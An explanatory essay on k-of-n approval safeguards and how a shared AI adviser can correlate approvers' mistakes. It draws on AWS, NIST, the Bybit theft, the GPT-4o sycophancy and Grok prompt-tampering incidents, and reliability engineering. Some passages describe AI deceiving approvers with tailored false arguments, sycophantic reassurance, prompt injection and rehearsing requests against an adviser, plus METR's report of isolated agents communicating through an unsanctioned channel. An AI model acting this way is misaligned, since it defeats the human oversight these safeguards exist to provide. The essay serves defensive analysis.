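# Shared AI advisers and the independence assumption in multi-party approval

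## What does a k-of-n approval rule protect against, and where does it assume independence?

Multi-party approval is a safeguard that lets an action go ahead only if several people consent. Banks use it for vaults, armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, and cloud-computing companies now offer it for administrative operations that could ruin a customer. In its general form, k-of-n approval, at least k of n named people must agree. The two-person rule, which security standards also call dual authorization or two-person control, is the case where k is 2. Requiring several approvals delays action, but it gives an organisation some assurance that no one person can do such damage alone, either by mistake or because they were bribed.

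People usually calculate the protection from a k-of-n rule as if nobody could mislead more than one approver at a time. If each approver would approve one bad request in ten, two approvers together should approve only one in a hundred. That calculation changes when both approvers consult the same AI system before deciding, or read a briefing it wrote. The system is then a shared adviser, and a single error in it, or a single attempt to steer people through it, can lead several approvers to make the same mistake. How much protection remains depends on how strongly the approvers' mistakes are correlated.

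Two-person control is older than computers and missile silos. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces it to the protection of money and the limiting of liability. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as constant surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. A second person who signs but would not recognise a wrong step does not meet that definition. The U.S. Air Force guards against both mistakes and wrongdoing with nuclear weapons through "no-lone zones", areas where at least two authorised people must be present for any task, so that nobody can carry out an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure alone.

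### One deployment, step by step

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers multi-party approval for a short list of operations. According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, these operations include giving a separate recovery account access to a sealed backup vault and importing the root certificate that a customer's payment keys depend on.

An administrator first picks the approvers. AWS's *Create an approval team* sets a minimum of three approvers and a threshold of two. AWS recommends a threshold below the size of the team, presumably so that one absent approver cannot block every request. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that once the team is active, any change to its members or threshold needs the team's own approval, so an administrator cannot quietly swap in friendlier approvers.

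AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes what happens when someone with the right permissions attempts the operation. AWS holds it as pending, opens a 24-hour approval session, and emails the approvers. Each follows a link to a portal that shows who is asking, for which operation, when, and from which account and region, along with any comments from the requester. The approver then approves or rejects the request, and no response counts as a rejection. With a threshold of three in a team of five, AWS runs the operation as soon as the third approval arrives.

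So a rejection is not a veto. Two members of a team of five may spot a fraud and vote no, and the operation still runs if the other three vote yes. The details that AWS lists for the portal show only who is requesting what. To judge whether the request is a good idea, an approver must rely on the requester's comments or look elsewhere, and an AI assistant is one obvious place to ask.

Pedersen separates the engineered part of two-person control, such as a vault with two locks, from the human part, which depends on people following a procedure. In the AWS system, software counts the approvals and people judge the requests, but the judging is checked less well. In March 2026 AWS added test sessions to confirm that approvers are active and reachable, and *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends running them every 90 days. These sessions don't test judgment,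 so an approver who says yes to everything within a minute would pass.

### What the NIST standard asks for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the catalogue from which US federal agencies, and many companies, choose their safeguards. Under its control AC-3(2), an organisation enforces dual authorization, the approval of two authorised individuals, for the privileged commands or other actions it selects. According to the accompanying discussion, dual authorization reduces the risk from insider threats. The discussion also recommends that organisations consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and consider the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response.

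Rotating approvers makes it harder for them to collude, meaning to agree between themselves to break the rule, because a corrupt approver cannot count on having the same partner next month. Rotation does not protect against an influence that the whole pool shares. If twelve people take turns and all rely on one adviser, every possible pair shares that adviser.

NIST requires much more when the two checkers are programs. For filters that inspect data as it passes between security domains, the same catalogue requires "redundant and independent" mechanisms. It defines these as mechanisms that use different code bases and supporting libraries (for example, two image filters that use different vendors' JPEG libraries) and run as separate processes. The aim is apparently to stop one malformed image from getting past two copies of the same code. For people, AC-3(2) requires only that there be two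 of them and that both be authorised. A related control on system changes, CM-5(4), which myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* reproduces, adds that they must have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. Neither control addresses where the two people get their information.

### Four threats under one rule

Standards and vendors give at least four reasons for requiring a second person, and they tend not to distinguish between them. The second person helps with each in a different way.

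Honest error is probably the most common problem that a k-of-n approval rule protects against. For example, a colleague may notice that a tired administrator has selected the wrong vault. Google's handbook on secure systems lists preventing mistakes first among the benefits of multi-party approval. This benefit depends on the colleague being likely to notice what the administrator missed, which is doubtful if both are working from the same outdated diagram.

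A corrupt insider, by contrast, must find a second corrupt person or approach an honest one, who may report him. Google's engineers count deterrence as a separate benefit, because an employee who attempts misconduct risks disciplinary action. Calculations of how approvers respond to bad requests leave out the attempts that deterrence prevents.

A k-of-n rule also protects against stolen credentials, where a thief has an approver's login without the approver knowing. *Multi-party Approval*, from the corporate data host Snowflake, describes a ransomware attacker who takes over one administrator's account and uses it to switch off multi-factor authentication or deactivate the customer's encryption keys. If a second administrator must approve, the attacker needs two accounts, but this adds much protection only if the second account is about as hard to steal as the first, and sometimes it is not.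 Google's engineers identify a weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, where all the parties use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise several. They recommend a further confirmation on a hardened mobile phone, which is a different platform with different flaws. They add that the phone, used by itself, gives no protection against a dishonest insider.

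AWS had a similar weakness. Its approvers all log in through one identity service, and an administrator of that service could reset their credentials and vote in their names. AWS (2026) responded in February by requiring a one-time password, sent to the approver's registered email address, with every vote. If the same administrator also runs the company's mail server, they could presumably read those passwords and still vote as the approvers.

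A deceived or persuaded insider means well but is wrong about what they are approving. Passwords don't help, because the person logging in is the authorized approver. Google's engineers allow for this when they write that an attacker must either compromise another person or prepare "a carefully constructed change that passes a peer review". The usual argument for requiring two approvers is that a single accident, lie or betrayal is no longer enough to get something approved. For lies, this holds only if each approver must be told a different one, and a forged invoice usually goes to both approvers in the same attachment. Bad advice from a shared AI system belongs in this category if somebody is using the system to mislead, and with honest errors if nobody is.

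### The arithmetic under independence

A wrongful approval occurs when an approver consents to a request they should have refused. Let p be the probability that one approver, considered alone, does this. For illustration, suppose p = 0.1, a value not based on any measurement.

Approvers' failures are statistically independent if learning that one or more approvers have failed does not change the probability that another fails. The joint failure probability is the probability that enough approvers wrongly approve the same request for it to go ahead. If all n approvers must agree and each fails independently with probability p, the probabilities multiply, so the joint failure probability is pⁿ. With p = 0.1, this is 0.01 for two approvers and 0.001 for three.

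When k of n are enough, one has to add up every way of reaching the threshold:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. If all five people vote under a three-of-five rule, exactly three can fail in ten ways, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², for a combined probability of 0.0081. Exactly four failures add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, which brings the total to about 0.0086.

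A three-of-five rule lets through more than eight times as many bad requests as three of three, even though two more people are looking, because the requester can now succeed with any three of the five. By the same method, the figure for the AWS minimum of two out of three is 0.028, nearly three times that for two of two. The added risk may well be acceptable in exchange for a rule that still works when someone is on holiday, since three of five lets through only about one-twelfth as many bad requests as a single approver would.

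All of that gain comes from the multiplication. The probability that two approvers both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. The first factor is 0.1 whether or not the approvers are independent, but the second is 0.1 only if they are. If whatever fooled the first approver is certain to fool the second, the second factor is 1, the product is 0.1, and the second signature adds no protection. NIST's control does not quantify the benefit of a second approval, so people seldom state or defend the independence assumption. They make it implicitly when they count two signatures as two checks.

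### Separate people, connected failures

Organisations choose approvers from different teams, give each one a separate login and have them report to different managers. This makes the approvers administratively independent, which an auditor can confirm from an organisation chart and a list of accounts. Statistical independence depends on which bad requests get past which people, and those records don't show that.

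Two accountants in different countries who have never met are almost completely separate administratively, but both will tend to catch a clumsy forgery and approve a superb one. Their errors are correlated because they review the same documents.

The usual measure of this is the pairwise correlation, written ρ (rho). Suppose approvers A and B both review the same 1,000 bad requests, and each wrongly approves 100 of them. The table shows how the requests divide up if the failures are independent and if ρ = 0.5.

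| | B wrongly approves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrongly approves** | 10 if independent; 55 if ρ = 0.5 | 90 if independent; 45 if ρ = 0.5 |
| **A refuses** | 90 if independent; 45 if ρ = 0.5 | 810 if independent; 855 if ρ = 0.5 |

For two approvers with the same p, the definition is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is how much the joint failure rate exceeds the rate expected under independence, and the denominator scales it so that ρ is 0 if A and B fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With 55 joint failures in 1,000, ρ = (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. Of the 100 bad requests that A lets through, B also lets through 55, compared with 10 if their failures were independent.

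Each approver's own record is identical in the two cases. An auditor who reviewed A's decisions and then B's would find a 10% failure rate for both people and no sign of trouble, although more than five times as many bad requests were getting past the pair. The difference appears only when someone lines up the two sets of decisions request by request. (With three or more approvers even the pairwise correlations do not settle how often all of them fail together, and any calculation needs a further assumption.)

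ρ can be positive because one approver influences another, as when the second voter defers to a senior colleague who has already said yes, or two friends cover for each other. Google's engineers describe similar pressure from the requester. An engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. They suggest independently auditing some or all approvals afterwards. Hiding the votes until everyone has voted would help with deference between approvers, and rotation helps with collusion.

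None of this protects against an outside cause that acts on each approver separately, such as a shared adviser. Such a cause can work even if the approvers never talk to each other or know who else is voting. Pedersen recounts two robberies in which an outside cause defeated the rule. In 1983 six armed men entered the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. An employee had told the gang which two. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards, who gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. In 2004 criminals took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. The next day the two men went to work, waited for their colleagues to leave and let the thieves in. The thieves took £26.5 million.

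Pedersen remarks that people often understand two-person control as a measure against collusion among insiders, whereas in these cases outsiders forced the insiders to collude. He leaves the question of which threats the control covers for later work. His cases involve threats of violence, which are very different from advice. But the Northern Bank gang also had to make a separate effort for each approver. They needed two houses, two sets of hostages and enough men to hold both overnight. Part of the protection in a two-person rule has always been the effort needed to reach the second person. An AI system that both people already consult can reach the second person without that extra effort.

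## How can one AI system reach every approver?

Suppose a company asks a hospital for a file of patient records for its research. The hospital has deleted the names, and it releases such files only if its privacy lawyer, head of research and security manager all consent. The file still contains full dates of birth and home postcodes, which someone could use to identify many of the patients, so all three should refuse.

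The three approvers worry about different things and read different parts of the application, so a fraudster would normally have to mislead each of them separately. If all three consult the same AI assistant, it could mislead them all at once in several ways, depending on what they use it for.

### Asking for an opinion

Three approvers might each ask the assistant, in their own words, whether a file without names is safe to release. Suppose the assistant tends to treat records without names as anonymous. The conversations are separate, but the same model answers in all of them, so all three approvers could get the same wrong answer even if nobody is trying to get the file released.

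If the three compared their answers, they would find the same conclusion in different words, because these systems vary their phrasing from one conversation to the next. They could easily mistake that for three separate opinions. The warning sign would be that none of the answers mentions postcodes, but people rarely notice such an omission unless they know to look for it.

The approvers keep some independence here because the assistant's answer depends on the question. The lawyer may paste in the list of the file's columns, and with "date of birth" in the question, the assistant may well answer correctly. The security manager may ask only about encryption, get a good answer, and approve on a point that nobody disputed. An approver who forms a view before asking also contributes some judgment of her own, although it would take experiments to show how often advice changes such views.

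### Reading the same summary

The application is sixty pages long, and the hospital's approval software attaches a one-page summary written by the assistant, perhaps with a recommendation next to the "approve" button. All three approvers then read the same words without having to ask the assistant anything, which removes the variation that separate conversations would introduce.

Here too, the omission can happen by accident, because a summary has to leave things out and a list of columns on page 41 is the sort of detail that gets dropped. Someone who can edit the summariser's instructions could also cause the omission deliberately with a single edit.

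The approvers would learn nothing by comparing notes, because they all read the same page. The protection now depends on whether anybody opens page 41. At this hospital, one careful reader can stop the release, but under a two-of-three rule she would also have to tell the others what she found.

Checking the summary line by line is hard. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a model combines many sources into one response, tracing each claim to its source becomes very difficult.

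### Consulting the assistant that drafted the request

The company's employee may have written the application with the same assistant that the approvers use. If the assistant tends to treat records without names as anonymous, the application will contain that mistake, stated confidently. When an approver then asks the assistant to check the argument, it is likely to miss the mistake because of the same tendency. This can happen even when the employee and the approver are both honest.

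A dishonest applicant benefits much more from it, because he can rehearse. He pastes in a draft, asks whether the hospital should approve it, and rewrites it until the answer is yes. Trying twenty drafts on the lawyer would make her suspicious, but he can try them on her AI adviser in an afternoon, and she sees only the last one. He might also use prompt injection, which means hiding text in the document that the approvers' assistants will treat as an instruction.

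Approvers who compared their three assessments with the application might notice the same phrases in all four documents. That wouldn't prove much, since any fair assessment repeats some of the application's language. Hidden text in the application would be better evidence, if someone thought to look for it.

### Confiding a doubt

The lawyer feels uneasy about the postcodes. Without an assistant, she might have mentioned this to the security manager. Instead she asks the assistant, gets a reassuring answer and drops the matter. The head of research had a similar worry about the dates of birth and did the same. Between them they had good reasons to refuse, but neither heard the other's, and the hospital's records show two approvals.

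A model that is merely too agreeable could cause this. The LessWrong essay suggests another reason the doubter gives way. When two people disagree, each can move towards the other, but a person can do little to change a model's view, so the person does most of the adjusting. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it seems plausible for an approver who is already unsure.

Giving each approver a different false argument to get the file released, such as a legal one for the lawyer and a technical one for the security manager, takes intent. That intent could come from someone who has tampered with the assistant's instructions or, more speculatively, from a goal the assistant acquired in training. The copies would not need to communicate, because the same model can follow the same instruction in three separate conversations. They might still do so, though. METR, an organisation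 that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

Comparing notes helps more when a shared adviser has raised doubts with each approver privately than it does with any other kind of shared advice. Two approvers who learned that they had both been worried would have a reason to open the file, and they may find that arguments tailored to each of them contradict each other. Hiding votes until everyone has voted therefore has a drawback, because it removes an occasion for doubts to surface. An organisation could have each approver write down their reasons privately, then circulate all the reasons before the final vote.

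### Different products built on one model

Perhaps the lawyer uses a legal research product, the head of research uses a general chatbot, and the security manager uses an assistant built into his monitoring software. An auditor would count three products from three suppliers, but all three could share a model lineage, meaning that they use the same base model, that one model was trained on another's outputs, or that their training data is largely the same.

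This takes no ill will, only purchasing decisions by suppliers whom the approvers have never met. Comparing notes could actually do harm, because agreement between three products with different names looks like confirmation. The hospital would have to ask each supplier which model it uses, and ask again later, because suppliers can switch. (Models from different companies may also make some of the same errors, which is a separate matter.)

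### One change, every conversation

The hospital could in principle find an assistant's tendencies by testing if they never changed. But developers change their assistants often, and one change can affect the advice every approver gets on the same day.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

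AWS limits voting to 24 hours, so voting on a request made that Saturday morning could have opened and closed while every approver who asked GPT-4o in ChatGPT was getting answers from the altered model.

OpenAI did not intend this. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so approvers had no notice that the adviser they used on Friday differed from the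 one they had used on Wednesday.

People who used the same model did not necessarily get the same advice. A sycophantic model's answer depends on who is asking, so a lawyer inclined to refuse may have found support for refusing. If the hospital's three approvers leaned different ways, such a model could preserve or deepen their disagreement. The danger is greater when all three would like to say yes, perhaps because a respected colleague is asking and they want to finish before the weekend. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved but do not measure whether it changed anyone's decision.

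The change to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was deliberate. Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, and like other chatbots it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered that prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review.

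Code review is a kind of multi-party approval, because a colleague has to look at a change before it takes effect. A person who evaded this one process could therefore change the advice Grok gave to everyone who consulted it on X. Those people might include approvers in other organisations whose own procedures were sound.

Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd. People who asked about business software got replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to VentureBeat, the replies were coherent and sometimes nuanced, but unrelated to the conversations. They were also public, so people could share screenshots and see the pattern. The hospital's approvers, by contrast, have private conversations, and an instruction designed to influence them would stay on the subject of patient records.

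xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on changes to them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The incident was not a one-off. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February xAI had already blamed an unauthorized change for an episode in which Grok briefly censored sources. In July Grok produced replies with Nazi references, and the company traced the cause to an update in code upstream of the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported.

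OpenAI and xAI were explaining their own failures, and both had reasons to make the causes sound innocent. xAI didn't name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. But both companies made the embarrassing admission that one change had altered the answers a very large number of people received, and users had seen it happen.

### How likely are approvers to share an adviser?

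After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". That describes how widely the system is used, but a safeguard depends on whether the approvers of one request use the same system.

If people choose assistants independently, the chance that two approvers use the same one is the sum of the squares of the assistants' market shares. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is. Suppose three assistants have 60%, 25% and 15% of users. Two approvers then share an assistant with probability 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 0.45.

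With three approvers, overlap is much more likely. All three use different assistants with probability 6 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.135, so at least two use the same one about 86% of the time. Even if the three assistants were equally popular, the figure would be 78%. Under a two-of-three rule, any two approvers can release the file.

This probably understates the problem in workplaces, because employees often don't get to choose their assistant. A hospital that handles patient records, or a government department with confidential files, has good reason to approve one assistant from a supplier that has accepted its data-protection terms, and to block the rest. Such a security policy makes the chance that two approvers share an adviser close to 1, whatever the market shares are.

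### The Bybit theft

The clearest precedent for one source misleading every approver at once is a theft that involved no deception by AI. On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was making a routine transfer from the cold wallet that held its reserves to a hot wallet it used to pay customers. The cold wallet released money only when three of six named people had signed, according to *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*, a lesson from the blockchain security company Cyfrin. The signers reviewed each transaction on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software.

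Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out the method from the altered code of that page. The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to insert their own code. For everyone else the page worked normally. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the code did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
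2. It put a different transaction in its place and sent that one to be signed.
3. It attached the resulting signature to the genuine transaction's details, which then went to the other signers.

The substitute transaction ran a small program belonging to the attackers with the wallet's own authority. The program replaced the wallet's rules with ones the attackers controlled. The transaction itself moved no money, but the attackers could then empty the wallet without anyone's signature. Rivas and colleagues put the loss at more than $1.4 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to North Korea.

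At Bybit, the approval rule worked as designed. The wallet software checked for valid signatures from enough authorized people and found them. The theft didn't require any signer to be disloyal or careless with a password. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank had to hold two households hostage, but the Bybit attackers reached all the signers through one developer's computer.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, an early account of the theft, said that the attackers had compromised the signers' devices, though a footnote warned that some of its findings were extrapolation. On the day of the theft, Safe was confident that nobody had exploited its official page, as Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* reported. Sygnia, a firm that investigated the theft, later traced the malicious code to Safe's infrastructure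 and found no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's. Safe confirmed this, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. The later account is worse news for anyone who relies on having several approvers, because the attackers needed only one attack to change the page that all the signers used. Infecting each signer's computer would have taken several attacks, and more signers would have meant more chances for one to fail.

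Comparing notes before signing would not have helped, because every signer would have described the same harmless transfer. Comparing them afterwards would have been difficult too. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft. Investigators confirmed the code's presence from copies in Chrome's cache.

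### What an independent display could have shown

The signers did have a second source of information in their hardware wallets, small devices that store signing keys and have their own screens. The altered web page could not control what those screens displayed. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who was the last of the three to sign, checked the web address and the destination on the page. According to Cyfrin, he said he "didn't check fully" on his hardware wallet. Andrew Fierman of the analytics company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM, in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device.

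A careful reader of that small screen could have noticed that the destination address was unfamiliar and that the operation type was 1 instead of 0. Type 0 is an ordinary call to another program, while type 1 (a "delegatecall") lets another program run as if it were part of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues consider the operation type the most important of the changed values.

They also doubt that many people would have noticed the substitution. When they displayed the genuine and substitute requests side by side, the two looked slightly different, but both contained long strings of code that nobody reads for meaning. Bybit had also signed a legitimate type-1 transaction in January, so a signer who noticed the 1 might have remembered that it had been fine last time. Some hardware wallets could not have displayed even this much and would have asked the owner to sign blind.

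Accounts of what the signers saw rely partly on inference. Rivas and colleagues assume that the web page displayed the intended transfer, because the attackers' code put the genuine details back after each signature. Zhou's statement on the day that all the signers had seen a disguised page with the correct address supports this. The evidence about what the hardware wallets showed is weaker. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed the requests on a browser wallet and on a different brand of device from Zhou's, and Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes only what the signers "likely saw". Apart from Zhou's admission, there is little direct testimony about what anybody checked.

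The usual remedy is to check the transaction on separate equipment. In its first article, Trail of Bits recommended running a verification script on another secure computer and comparing the output byte by byte with the hardware wallet's screen. In a later article, the company conceded that a rigorous check takes several minutes per transaction and that few users, if any, do it routinely. It now recommends a standard that lets the hardware wallet display a plain sentence the user can understand, such as an offer to swap a stated amount of one currency for at least a stated amount of another.

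Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that compares each signed transaction with fixed policies, without human attention. Bybit had an automated "AI Risk Engine" that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it did not stop the theft. According to Communications of the ACM, monitoring a developer's computer at Safe was probably outside the engine's scope.

For the hospital, the equivalent of a hardware wallet would be a list of the file's columns that a simple program, not the assistant, generates from the file. Approvers would notice "postcode" on that list more readily than "PC_RES_7". But the list can only help with factual errors, like a mismatch between the transaction on the device and the one on the page at Bybit. If the assistant's mistake is an opinion, such as that postcodes are harmless without names, no device can display the correct version, and the approvers need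 a judgment from someone who reached it another way.

### When the law requires two people to check one system

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check the same output of a remote biometric identification system, such as one that matches a face from a street camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

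The word "separately" should stop one checker from simply agreeing with the other, but it does not require them to use different information. Two officers could apparently comply even if they both looked at the same two photographs and the same confidence score on the same screen.

The officers' mistakes would then be correlated even if both were careful. A system that searches millions of faces returns the one most like the face on the camera. If the right person isn't in the database, it returns the closest lookalike, and a face that fools one careful officer is likely to fool the next. Under Article 14, people overseeing a system should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, but even an officer without that bias can mistake one face for a very similar one. The second officer's check would be more independent if she started from something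 the system had not selected, such as a travel record or a shift rota showing where the person was at the time.

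## How do reliability engineers handle failures with a shared cause?

Two officers who compare the same two photographs are in much the same position as two pressure sensors connected to a pipe at the same point. If solids block that point, neither sensor will detect a rise in pressure, even if both work perfectly. Engineers call the failure of several redundant parts through one shared cause a common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and other industries have followed. They have ways to estimate how much protection a duplicate adds once they account for such failures.

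### Root causes and coupling factors

Duplicated pumps or sensors fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict, because they usually share a manufacturer, an installation crew and a service technician. The technician often services them on the same afternoon. They may also be in the same room, where a flood that reaches one will probably reach the other.

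Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into two elements in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure, and correcting it would prevent that failure and others like it. The coupling factor is what the parts have in common that exposes all of them to the root cause. Suppose a technician miscalibrates two pressure sensors because his reference gauge is wrong. The faulty gauge is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that he used it on both sensors. If he had calibrated one of them with an accurate gauge, only the other would have been wrong.

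Analysts look for both the root cause and the coupling factor because the remedies differ. Checking the reference gauge every month makes each sensor more reliable, which reduces both single and joint failures. Giving the second sensor to another technician makes a joint failure less likely without making either sensor more reliable. Engineers also weaken coupling factors by putting duplicates in separate rooms or buying them from different designers.

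Failures with a shared cause need not happen at the same moment. Heat or vibration may wear out two pumps over several months, and if nobody tests them in the meantime, the operators will discover both failures on the day they need a pump. Smith and Watson's definition of 1980, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascades, where the failure of one part brings down the next. (Among approvers, a junior who defers to a senior colleague's vote would be a cascade, while a shared adviser would be a common cause.)

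When analysts know of a shared cause, such as the blocked pipe connection, they can add it to their calculations as a separate event with its own probability. They rarely know every shared cause, so they cover the rest with a single number estimated from experience.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest and most widely used method for handling shared-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a part's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables all its duplicates. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of the part's failures that are of the second kind.

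Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails to start on 1% of the occasions when operators need it, and β = 0.1. These are illustrative figures. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Split each pump's failure probability of 0.01 into a shared part, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and an individual part, 0.009.
2. Multiply the individual parts to find how often both pumps fail for unrelated reasons: 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
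3. Add the shared part, which needs no multiplying because one event disables both pumps: 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081.

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities would have given 0.0001, which is almost eleven times too low. Only one failure in ten has a shared cause, but shared causes account for over 90% of the cases where both pumps fail.

A third identical pump would barely help. The chance that all three fail for unrelated reasons is less than one in a million, but the chance of a shared failure remains 0.001, so the total falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If failures were independent, a third pump would cut the total by a factor of 100. Separating the pumps helps much more. If using different crews and different rooms cuts β from 0.1 to 0.05, the failure probability of the original pair drops by almost half, to about 0.0006. Using pumps that fail half as often instead would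 lower it only slightly further, to about 0.0005.

The result therefore depends mostly on β, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Many engineers estimate it with a checklist. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 that scores a system on eight factors, including separation, similarity, training and operating procedures. The worst marks on all eight give a β of 0.30, and the best give 0.001. Procedures carry the most weight, followed by physical separation. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives values from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and from 0.005 to 0.05 for the logic units that process their signals. The β of 0.1 in the pump example is at the high end of the sensor range.

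Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC scores seem arbitrary and that even a system's designers find many of the questions hard to answer. The standard may also direct attention to the wrong defences. In *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) compared the standard's checklist with historical safety data from railways. She found that how people operated the equipment contributed most to common-cause failures, whereas the standard emphasises design.

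### Three or more parts

Under the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every duplicate. With two pumps, a shared cause disables both by definition, but with three it may disable only two. For example, a technician might fit the wrong seal to two pumps and run out of time before reaching the third.

The table below gives invented results for 10,000 starts of a group of three pumps. It leaves out cases where pumps happen to fail together for unrelated reasons, because these would add about the same number of failures to both columns.

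| Pumps that failed | Times in the record | Times according to the beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 285 | 285 |
| Exactly two | 9 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 12 |

Each pump failed 107 times on average, and 12 of those failures had a cause that affected at least one other pump, so β is 12/107, or about 0.11. The model then implies 12 occasions when all three pumps failed. A plant that needs one working pump would expect twice as many emergencies as it really had. A plant that needs two would expect 12 emergencies and have 15. So the beta-factor model can err in either direction, depending on how many parts have to fail before the system does. (For a two-of-three approval rule, where two misled people are enough, it would err towards optimism.)

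The alpha-factor model corrects this by counting failures of each size separately. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, define α_k as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k parts of the group fail:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events that disabled k parts, and m is the number of parts in the group. The record above has 300 events, so α₁ = 285/300 = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. From these fractions and the overall failure rate of one pump, an analyst can calculate the chance of losing any particular pair, or all three, and add up the chances of the combinations that would disable the plant.

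The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this model in its risk calculations for each operating reactor and takes the fractions from plant records. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, staff search the equipment failure reports that plants file and pick out failures that contributed to a common-cause event, a kind of record that few other fields have. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) used the fifteen years of data up to 2020 so that the estimates would reflect current practice.

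Alpha factors describe how many parts fail together but not why. Suppose a pump fails because its crew fitted the wrong seal, and a different crew maintains the second pump. The alpha factors for the group still include floods, bad lubricant and every other shared cause in the record, although none of them caused this failure. The nuclear industry complained to the NRC that this biases the assessment of such events. Ma and colleagues therefore prefer a separate set of alpha factors for each coupling factor. An analyst can then leave out the coupling factors that the two pumps do not share, such as a common crew.

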